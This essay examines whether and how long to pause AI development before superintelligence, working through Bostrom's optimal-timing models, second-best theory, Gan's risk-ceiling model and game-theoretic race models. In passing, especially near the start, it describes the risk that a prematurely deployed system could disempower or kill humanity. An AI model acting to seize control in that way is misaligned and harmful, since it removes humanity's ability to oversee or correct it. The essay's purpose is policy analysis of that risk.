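# The gap between an ideal pause before superintelligence and the pauses that can be achieved

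## What an ideal pause is and why it may be out of reach

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The leading AI companies are working towards it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about how much time should pass first. Those who want a delay argue that research on making such a system safe is slow, and that a system deployed too early could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Those who want speed answer that people die every day of diseases that it might cure. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give the people now alive the longest and best lives in expectation. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first.

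The ideal pause is the delay that a single decision-maker with full control over the timing of superintelligence would choose. For most of the paper, Bostrom, a philosopher, calculates as if someone had that control and only needed to pick the right date. Near the end, he writes that nobody has it, and that for this reason among others his calculations do not by themselves support any policy. An argument for the ideal pause supports a real one only to the extent that the two are similar, and it is very doubtful that they are.

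Bostrom's calculations rest on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. He leaves the interests of later generations for future work. He also declines to draw an exact line between superintelligence and AGI (AI at roughly human level across nearly every field). He treats the launch as one event, though he grants that real deployment may be gradual.

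### The time before the capability exists and the delay after it

Bostrom splits the time before launch into two parts:

T = T_agi + T_pause

T_agi is the time from today until AGI is technically ready to deploy. T_pause is any deliberate delay between then and full-scale deployment. If AGI is ready in five years and its owner holds it back for one more, full-scale deployment comes six years from now.

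Bostrom thinks T_agi, the time until AGI, is hard to change by much because it depends on the technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. In at least some scenarios, a few company leaders or policymakers control T_pause, the delay between AGI and its full deployment, and they may by then be thinking harder about the consequences. Bostrom also expects a month of delay to improve safety more after AGI arrives than before. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study its forerunners and guess at its design. Once it exists, they can run the actual system in confinement, look for its failures and use it to help with their work. The catastrophe probability (the chance that deploying the system kills or disempowers humanity, though Bostrom counts only extinction) should therefore fall fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI arrives. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow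 to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take longer to deploy it fully. On many of his assumptions, that delay lasts from months to a few years.

The claim that a late delay is worth more than an early one seems better supported than the claim that it is easier to choose. Competition continues after AGI exists. A company that holds back a finished system has rivals with nearly finished ones, and it probably forgoes more income than it would have at any earlier point. A late delay does need fewer people to agree. Slowing the whole field for years requires thousands of researchers and investors to behave differently, whereas one board can refuse to deploy its company's system, though its rivals can still deploy theirs.

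Joe Carlsmith, who works at the leading AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, raises a different doubt in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He considers it most reasonable to restrain development repeatedly, with standards that developers must meet at each new level of capability before they go on. Under that plan, there is no single moment at which T_agi ends and T_pause begins.

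### Why nobody holds the knob

Carlsmith describes idealised restraint as restraint that works on every relevant actor, starts and stops by rational decision, and has no notable side effects apart from the delay. Bostrom's three obstacles are roughly the opposites of those conditions: nobody fully controls the timeline, different actors want different dates, and measures that change the date also change other things.

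Developers can hold back only their own systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), petition signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta conceded that "intense competitive pressure" makes it too risky for any company to slow down alone. Chip makers have wider influence because, as Carlsmith points out, the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies, including TSMC, which manufactures the chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Restricting that supply would slow many developers at once, but these companies have little reason to restrict sales to their own customers unless a government makes them, and better algorithms would let developers get more out of the chips they already own. Investors influence T_agi through the money they supply, but if one withdraws from a race this profitable,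 another can step in.

Governments can forbid, license or tax activities only within their own borders. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation and much less so about international regulation, where no body has the authority of a national government. Political institutions also move slowly compared with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

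Voters mostly act through governments, and they may not want the same pause a planner would. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves open whether a popular coalition against AI would object to its development or only to its deployment, and warns that national security arguments tend to override even strong domestic concerns. A public that tolerated development but resisted deployment would be asking for something close to what Bostrom recommends, though it would take luck for the resistance to peak in the right year.

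The actors would want different dates even if they agreed on every fact. An eighty-year-old with a bad heart loses more from a ten-year wait than a healthy student, who can wait for the odds to improve. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The actors also disagree about the facts. Carlsmith notes that someone who thinks the danger isn't real may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Bostrom also notes that some people have private reasons to hurry, such as profit or glory.

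Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, goes further and denies that Bostrom has described what most people want. He suggests that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for living to a thousand. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, as a reasonable minimum, before anyone launches superintelligence. Haggstrom cites no survey and is guessing about the ordinary person. But if he is anywhere near right, people disagree about what the ideal pause is, even before they consider who could carry it out.

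The obstacle of other effects applies both to measures intended to delay AI and to measures with other aims. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. People propose or reject these mainly for reasons unrelated to the arrival of AGI, yet each would probably slow it a little. They are therefore timeline interventions, which are measures that change when advanced AI arrives or is deployed, whether or not that is their purpose. A measure meant only to delay AI will also affect who builds it, in which country and under whose supervision. Some ways of trying to reach the best date also carry a real risk of producing a much worse one.

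### The theory of the second best

Bostrom titles this part of his paper "Theory of second best", after a result in economics that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in general form in 1956. Economists can write down the conditions an economy must satisfy to be efficient, but Lipsey and Lancaster showed that satisfying more of them does not always bring an improvement. As *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* summarises the result, when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, removing one violation is not guaranteed to help, and adding another could.

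Suppose a factory pollutes and has no competitors. Its monopoly leads it to produce too little, because scarcity keeps the price up, but it also has a reason to produce too much, because its neighbours bear part of the harm from its pollution. These two faults partly cancel. If the government can't tax or limit the pollution but breaks up the monopoly anyway, output and pollution will both rise, and the neighbours may lose more than the customers gain.

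Lipsey and Lancaster's mathematics also applies outside economics, as *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues. The conditions for an ideal pause are that everyone stops and that they stop for the right length of time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the right length is 24 months and that the most careful developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the rivals refuse to stop, a six-month pause gives the careful developer time for safety work and lets the nearest rival draw level. An 18-month pause is much closer to the ideal length, but it puts a less careful developer in front for a year.

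According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, closeness to the ideal is a safe guide if we describe each option by the things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better than less. Months of delay meet neither condition. They are good only for what people do with them, and past some point, which depends on who else has stopped, a longer delay is worse.

The second-best theorem shows only that a nearly ideal pause is not guaranteed to do good, not that an imperfect one does harm, so each real proposal needs its own evidence. The Cato Journal version of *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as a device for blackboard demonstrations that cannot advance the analysis of public issues, and the theorem alone does count equally against nearly any partial reform. It also counts against Bostrom's motto. In his models, moving fast before AGI is beneficial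 partly because a careful pause follows. If that pause then proves impossible, moving fast may have been a mistake.

### A frontrunner's pause, a moratorium and a prohibition

Bostrom thinks a pause would have the fewest side effects if the leading developer took it alone. When AGI becomes possible, the developer would use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions while staying ahead. This requires no new agency or enforcement, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear enough, the competitor may agree to stop too, which would extend the pause. But the lead may be too short to allow much of a pause. In 2026, Bostrom judged that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was only a few months.

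Carlsmith adds a case missing from Bostrom's scheme, in which a developer drops out of the race and accepts falling behind. Like the frontrunner's pause, this is unilateral, meaning that one developer or state stops while others continue. A developer that drops out can move its staff to safety research and share the results, but the companies still racing continue to pose the risk that made it stop.

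A government moratorium can last longer than any company's lead, but it can also last too long. Bostrom thinks officials are more likely to lift it on time if they adopt it as a technical measure than if a mass movement wins it by making the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A government could instead allow development once a system meets stated safety standards. Bostrom considers that better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough. Carlsmith is more optimistic. Builders of nuclear plants and passenger aircraft already have to make detailed safety cases, and he sees no good reason to ask less of a company whose mistake could kill everyone.

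An international ban on new frontier systems, meaning the most capable of their time, would also apply to the foreign rivals that a national moratorium leaves free to continue. If it had effective verification and no military exemption, it would avoid some of the dangers of national bans. But strict global enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, so more effective enforcement raises the risk that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. If enforcement were loose, development would move to states that refused to join or to secret programmes in states that had joined. Bostrom sees more promise in a smaller agreement between the United States and China. If their projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

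Somebody would then have to decide when work may resume, and Carlsmith considers this one of the hardest parts. A domestic regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors, but an international body would need to see each side's most valuable methods, and each side would assume that some of the staff were passing them to the other. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by leaving out any procedure for restarting, but that would make a permanent ban more likely.

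### Bostrom's list of possible harms

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the effort to bring one about, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits of AI. He calls such backfires numerous and quite plausible, but he offers almost nothing in the way of evidence for them, and they are best read as conjectures to test. They fall into seven families:

- Displacement, in which the work moves to laxer countries, underground projects, the military, or the covert programmes of treaty members.
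- Overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and AI leaps ahead when it ends.
- Lost credibility, because a pause came too early to be of use, or because nobody heeded the warnings and no catastrophe followed.
- Political reaction: companies close ranks against safety researchers, some campaigners turn to violence, opinion polarises, and states compete harder for a technology they now see as strategic.
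- Bad government, either as box-ticking that leaves the real risks alone or as an apparatus of control that drifts towards totalitarianism.
- Costs of the waiting itself, such as recession, a more zero-sum politics, and longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Ossification, in which a temporary pause becomes a lasting or permanent ban.

Bostrom does suggest a mechanism for ossification. Decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick could postpone each launch date, and their successors could do the same, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but puts it off every day. He expects competition to prevent this if there are many developers, so the worry applies mostly to a single dominant actor or a coordinated international body.

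The fourteen harms cannot simply be added together, since a pause that lets development continue elsewhere is unlikely to lead to a permanent worldwide ban. Several of the harms, including the discredited warnings and the closing of ranks, could result from a campaign that never achieves a pause. Bostrom grants that a failed campaign might also do some good, for instance by winning money for safety research as a milder alternative. Carlsmith shares many of these worries and puts more weight on two others, that restraint could concentrate power over AI in one project or state and that democracies could fall behind authoritarian rivals. He still thinks serious effort towards restraint is worthwhile, even if it gains only a few years.

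## Models of the best delay for a single decision-maker

If somebody controlled the launch date, the right delay would depend on how dangerous the system is now, how fast it is becoming safer and what people lose while they wait. Bostrom's first model of these quantities can be solved by hand.

### The basic model

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at m0 = 1/40 a year, or 2.5 per cent. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about m1 = 1/1400 a year, or 1,400 more years of life on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

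The catastrophe probability is p0 today, and safety research lowers it at a steady proportional rate r. After t years it is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt)

A fall of 20 per cent a year means r = −ln(0.8), or about 0.223. The number of years a person can expect to live if the launch comes after t years is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term is the number of years before launch. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

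At the best date, waiting slightly longer neither adds to E nor takes away from it, so its slope is zero. Taking the derivative and cancelling the common factors leaves

m1 − m0(1 − p) + r·p = 0

The middle term is the cost of waiting: each year a fraction m0 of the population dies, and each of those people loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The last term is the gain, because each year of research removes about r·p of the risk. The tiny first term stands for the extra time people live before the launch. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

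p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If today's risk is already below p*, the best delay is zero. Otherwise it is the time that p0 takes to fall to p*:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

The threshold p* doesn't depend on how dangerous the system was at the start. When risk falls by 20 per cent a year, p* is 9.8 per cent, whether the risk began at 20 per cent or 80. A planner who repeats the calculation every year will also keep getting the same launch date if safety research goes as expected.

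Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives an immediate launch if the risk falls by only 2 per cent a year, because deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but only 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent a year, because the safety work is soon done.

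### The cost of missing the best date

The figures in the table, which are not Bostrom's own, come from putting two starting risks into his formula for E(t), with risk falling by 20 per cent a year in both cases.

| Launch | Expected years of life if p0 = 20% | Expected years of life if p0 = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 280 |
| After half a year | 1,136 | 394 |
| At the best date | 1,169 (after 3.2 years) | 1,006 (after 9.4 years) |
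| After 20 years | 863 | 857 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

At a starting risk of 20 per cent, a perfectly timed pause adds 49 years to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, a gain of about 4 per cent. A half-year pause provides a third of that gain. A pause of more than about 7.7 years is worse than no pause, and a permanent ban lowers life expectancy by 1,080 years.

Suppose an attempt to pause ends either at the best date or in a permanent ban. A 4 per cent chance of the ban is enough to cancel the gain from pausing. If the longest achievable pause is half a year, a 1.4 per cent chance is enough. Whether such chances are realistic depends on how often temporary moratoria have become permanent.

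If the starting risk (p0) is 80 per cent, attempting a pause is worthwhile unless the chance that it leads to a permanent ban is at least about 75 per cent. Even a pause twice as long as the ideal triples life expectancy compared with launching now. People who disagree about whether a clumsy pause would be worse than none may therefore disagree mostly about the starting risk.

Both columns assume that researchers use the time well. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent throughout the pause, each year of waiting would reduce expected life by about 27 years and bring no benefit.

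The figure of 1,400 years has little effect on the best delay. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best delay is 3.2 years, and it would be 3.1 years if a successful launch made people immortal. The size of the gain matters more when it is small. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be 8 years.

### Impatience, quality of life and fear of loss

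Bostrom then drops the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, so there is less reason to hurry. In the 20 per cent example, his formula gives a best delay of 3.7 years, up from 3.2.

Discounting instead shortens the best delay if life after the launch is also much better, because someone who dislikes waiting wants that life to start soon. If they expect life to be twice as good, the best delay is 3.1 years without discounting and 1.5 years with it.

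People may also value their first extra decade of life more than their hundredth. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When Bostrom adds a moderate aversion to such gambles, using estimates from health economics, the best delays grow somewhat longer and an immediate launch is best in fewer cases.

The economist Charles Jones found a much stronger effect of diminishing returns in a 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises. Jones's planner chooses how long to keep running an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people who are already rich. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept far more risk in total. However, the planner decides only when to stop and cannot wait while the system becomes safer.

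### The assumed burst of safety progress

Bostrom says that several simplifications do not hold in reality, including a steady rate of safety progress. His advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on replacing that steady rate with one that changes over four phases after AGI. Progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months and still fast for about another year. For several years after that, it returns to roughly its pace before AGI as the easier problems run out, and then it becomes very slow indefinitely.

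The resulting pauses tend to be short because the threshold p* rises sharply when risk starts falling more slowly. Under the basic formula, without discounting, p* is about 2 per cent while risk is falling by 70 per cent a year, so waiting is better unless the system's risk is already below that. Once the fall slows to 2 per cent a year, p* is about 54 per cent, and any system with a lower risk should be launched. The planner therefore waits until the rapid fall in risk ends and launches soon after, often with considerable risk remaining.

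The same burst is a reason to reach AGI sooner. When Bostrom lets the planner speed up AGI development as well as choose the pause, the best launch often comes earlier than it would have by default. In one of his cases, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch comes after 1.3 years.

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of safety progress, but he chose the rates in his eight scenarios himself, without measurements. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. Gan cites Amodei's argument that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but treats it as a reason for optimism, not as an estimate that a regulator could rely on. Even if Amodei is right, it isn't clear that this supports Bostrom's argument, because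 faster progress before AGI also makes the earlier years more valuable and weakens the case for rushing through them.

### Letting safety tests set the date

In a further model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the planner knows how dangerous the system is. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk at that moment. The planner uses the result to revise their estimate of the risk, then decides whether to launch or keep working.

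A single test of this sort is informative but crude. By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk across the seven possibilities from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64. (These figures follow from the set-up but are not in the paper.) Repeated tests can expose a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

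When tests are available, the best delay depends on their results. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The expected delay is still short in most of Bostrom's scenarios, usually a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous. A fixed-length moratorium gives up the ability to adjust the delay in response to test results, and so does a company that commits to a launch date it must meet. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

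### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In Bostrom's models, the main drawback of waiting is the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. Gan leaves these out and considers two promises a regulator might want to make. One is a risk ceiling, which caps the danger of catastrophe in any month, and the other is a deadline, which caps how many months late any level of AI capability may arrive. In the main scenario the deadline is 12 months, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That year is the catch-up time, though Gan calls the 12-month allowance the lead. Gan treats the lead as fixed and does not model how the rival reacts.

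The danger in any month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · speed] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best system, speed is how fast F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability running at all. The term k(F) · speed is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the existing system can still cause a catastrophe.

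Suppose that a developer pauses, moves its researchers' computing power to safety work, and afterwards follows its original path to the end. Let A be all the danger still to come on that path, w the monthly danger of standing still, and m the safety knowledge that a month of work adds. In a pause of δ months the total danger falls by

[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] · (mA − w)

The first bracket is always positive, so a pause of any length helps if mA, the danger that a month of learning removes from the future, exceeds w, and doesn't help otherwise. Each month of learning shrinks the danger ahead and the danger of waiting in the same proportion, so either every month up to the deadline is worth taking or none is. The developer should therefore pause for the whole lead or not at all.

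Gan proves that this also holds if some safety knowledge becomes obsolete as systems advance. The result holds only for a planner who cares only about the total danger of catastrophe and who resumes along the prescribed path. In Bostrom's model, people keep dying of old age during the wait however much AI safety improves. The harm from another year of waiting stays about the same while the benefit shrinks, so he finds that an intermediate delay is best.

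The ceiling also requires that the pause begin before the danger first exceeds it, and that the existing system stay below it during the pause. The pause must last long enough to keep later, stronger systems under the ceiling and still end within the lead.

Gan quantifies this with a scenario whose main judgements come from the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, progress at full speed from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. The ceiling is a hazard of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies.

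In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, but half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end. An immediate pause would then have to last 35.5 months to keep the final systems under the ceiling, but only 12 months are available. With constant productivity and no obsolescence, the pause would have to last 17.2 months, which is still longer than the time available.

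If the regulator accepts about three times as much danger each month, a 12-month pause can work in the first version only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 of the original 18. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge becomes obsolete before the most dangerous systems arrive, and if it starts later, the developer has already exceeded the ceiling.

The comparison of start dates is also a partial check on Bostrom's preference for a late pause. With no ceiling, a 12-month pause in the basic version of Gan's scenario does most good at the very beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15. Tripling the productivity of later research doesn't change that, and obsolescence alone moves the best start by only two months. When Gan assumes both, the best start moves to month 9.2, but this lowers the remaining risk only to 27 per cent, from 30 for an immediate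 pause. These results don't refute Bostrom, because his burst could be much larger than a tripling. But most of his models leave out any danger from AI before the launch, though one variant doubles the death rate once AGI exists, which makes the best pause somewhat shorter. Gan's comparison suggests that a late pause is clearly better only if researchers learn much faster from the finished system and building that system is itself fairly safe.

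What the developer does after the pause can matter as much as its length. Available computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computers instead of half. Gan considers a plan in which the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety and then gives safety all the capacity that the research programme no longer needs. With this plan the developer can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers, however, get no service for 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive, no plan can keep both promises.

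Growing computing power also bears on Bostrom's worry about overhang. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the developer moves through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. If it starts after month 12.8, the same pause raises the risk. The result assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If haste is more dangerous than that, as people who worry about overhang believe, the early pause could also do harm.

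The scenario's figures rest on judgement rather than estimates, including the 75 per cent and the effect of safety research, which Gan sets by assuming that a 12-month pause would bring the risk down to 40 per cent. The model also assumes that the developer obeys and that somebody can measure the monthly danger. The 35.5 months therefore illustrates how badly two reasonable-sounding promises can conflict, but it is little guide to how long a real pause would need to be.

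### Whose losses count

In the basic model, the planner launches at a risk of 9.8 per cent because 2.5 per cent of the people who matter die each year. A planner who cares about humanity's survival loses much less by waiting. Damon Binder modelled that choice in 2021. In Bostrom's summary, this planner should launch when the proportional improvement in safety has slowed to match the risk of extinction from other causes.

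Suppose, for illustration, that this background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the other numbers are those in the first column of the table. The planner should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.4 per cent, which takes 17 years instead of 3.2. The 20-year pause that took 257 years of expected life from the present generation is now close to ideal. Even if a permanent ban counted as a total loss, its probability would have to reach about 18 per cent to cancel the gain from a perfect pause. In the 20 per cent case, no change to discounting or to the value of longer life alters the best delay nearly as much as adding this background risk.

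Haggstrom therefore objects to the choice of the person-affecting view. Much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, and in a 2003 paper he showed that very long delays could be justified for their sake. Haggstrom thinks that openly stating the restriction to the person-affecting view lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions when challenged. He insists that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave until later, since "later" may not come.

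When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, commenters pressed the same point. He answered that philosophers commonly work out what follows from a position that people take seriously, and that he had done this for future generations in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their living citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends with the present generation. The critic seems right. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will outlast every current voter. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival would make the best delay longer.

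Another objection concerns Bostrom's simplest comparison, between launching now and never launching. Launching now raises life expectancy as long as the catastrophe probability is below 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. Bostrom notes that one can also read the catastrophe probability as the share of the population that the launch is expected to kill. Judged by life expectancy, a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

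Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level. He added that killing people differs morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the lottery would produce extreme inequality between survivors and victims. These are fair answers about the 97 per cent, but the comparison also applies at lower risks. At the best date in the worked example, the risk is still 9.8 per cent, which on the same measure is equivalent to killing about one person in ten.

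The models also leave out much of what living people want. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter observed that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed. He thinks concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, and he guesses in the paper that the two roughly cancel. He would leave the wish that the world not end to a separate analysis. This is hard to accept, because people alive now have that wish, and an analysis limited to their interests can still include their interest in what happens after they die.

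Critics also complained that the paper gives too little attention to ways of living longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that these could change the best delay. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is still decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

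Haggstrom worries most that policymakers will take the numbers literally, a prospect he says gives him nightmares. He fears the numbers will encourage Amodei, whom he considers already highly motivated to press ahead. Despite his disclaimer about policy, Bostrom writes without qualification that the right comparison is with surgery, not Russian roulette, and that life expectancy is "clear[ly]" higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the LessWrong text, he calls the claim about life expectancy only "plausible".

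A developer that cited the paper as a reason for speed would also have to accept the rest of its calculation. If the developer's leaders thought the risk was 20 per cent and falling by a fifth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula would be to hold back a finished system for more than three years.

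## Models of rival developers and states

A developer whose nearest rival is six months behind can't hold back a finished system for three years and still launch first. Bostrom's planner doesn't face this problem because no one else in his models can launch a system. Game theorists study the problem by giving each player its own goals and looking for stable outcomes, in which no player would do better by changing course alone, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

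### The least careful team and the most optimistic one

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. Several teams compete, and each decides how careful to be, but care slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the model with showing that competition leads teams to skimp on safety, especially when they know a lot about each other's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it ahead. This complicates a pause agreement, because inspectors who check whether a rival has stopped may also learn how far it has got.

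In the same year, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which can arise without rivalry. Suppose that several developers share the same goal, that any of them can end a pause alone, and that each honestly estimates whether resuming would do more good than harm. Even if the estimates are right on average, the pause ends as soon as the most optimistic developer concludes that resuming would do more good, and that developer is likely to be badly mistaken.

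If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to resume, the chance that at least one does so and breaks the pause is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent. To bring the chance for five developers down to 10 per cent, each developer's chance of error would have to fall to about 2 per cent.

The 41 per cent figure assumes that developers err independently. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their mistakes probably coincide more often, which makes a break in the pause less likely. But a developer with rivals also has reasons to resume other than an honest estimate of the common good. The usual remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to give weight to what the others think before acting alone, and that appeals mainly to people who share a goal.

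### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues adapt the race to two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe lowers both states' scores by C. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

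"Pause" therefore has an unusual meaning here. A paused state goes on developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, and it can still win. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A higher σ makes the result depend more on luck. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. With σ at 0.1, the odds rise about 4.5 times.

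Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it does better to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15) · (1 − e^(−B)) · q − 1

If its rival races, it does better to pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85 · W/0.15) · (e^B − 1) · q − 1

The table shows the lowest C that satisfies each condition. The numbers are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper itself. When the winner takes everything, defeat scores zero, so C measures the drop from defeat to catastrophe relative to the drop from victory to defeat.

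| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any cost | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four strategic worlds. The equal rivals in the first row are in Preemption, where both race, if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each state will pause only if it believes the other will. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each state pauses out of self-interest alone, whatever the other does.

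The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. With the numbers in the last two rows, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races when C is between 1.0 and 3.7. The Laggard's chance of winning then rises from 10 to 33 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5 per cent, because the paused Frontrunner will probably still win and the model assumes that its victory would be safe. Under that generous assumption, a pause by one state can never raise the total risk.

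Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15 per cent figure, basing it on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median estimates for extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. If the danger were 5 per cent, the equal rivals in the first row would need a C of 2.9 rather than 1.6 for a mutual pause to be stable, because racing would end badly less often.

A government that regards human extinction as far worse than defeat could easily have a C above 3, but it is unclear whether governments do. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising, though they concede that competition still dominates. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. These are evidence of concern, but none of them measures C, and a government can found a safety institute while still fearing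 its rival more. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### If the winner takes everything

Some opponents of a pause argue that rivals can't cooperate over superintelligence however dangerous they think it is. Countries that expect to deal with each other indefinitely can keep agreements because a country that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. But the first country to build superintelligence might gain a permanent lead, so the others couldn't punish it afterward. It could also do the decisive work in secret, because capabilities research can look just like safety research until it succeeds.

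According to this argument, nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a rival will cheat, so a government should choose the action it would regret least in the worst case. Since nothing would be worse than letting a rival win permanent supremacy, it should race. Each government can expect the others to reason the same way, which gives it another reason to start at once.

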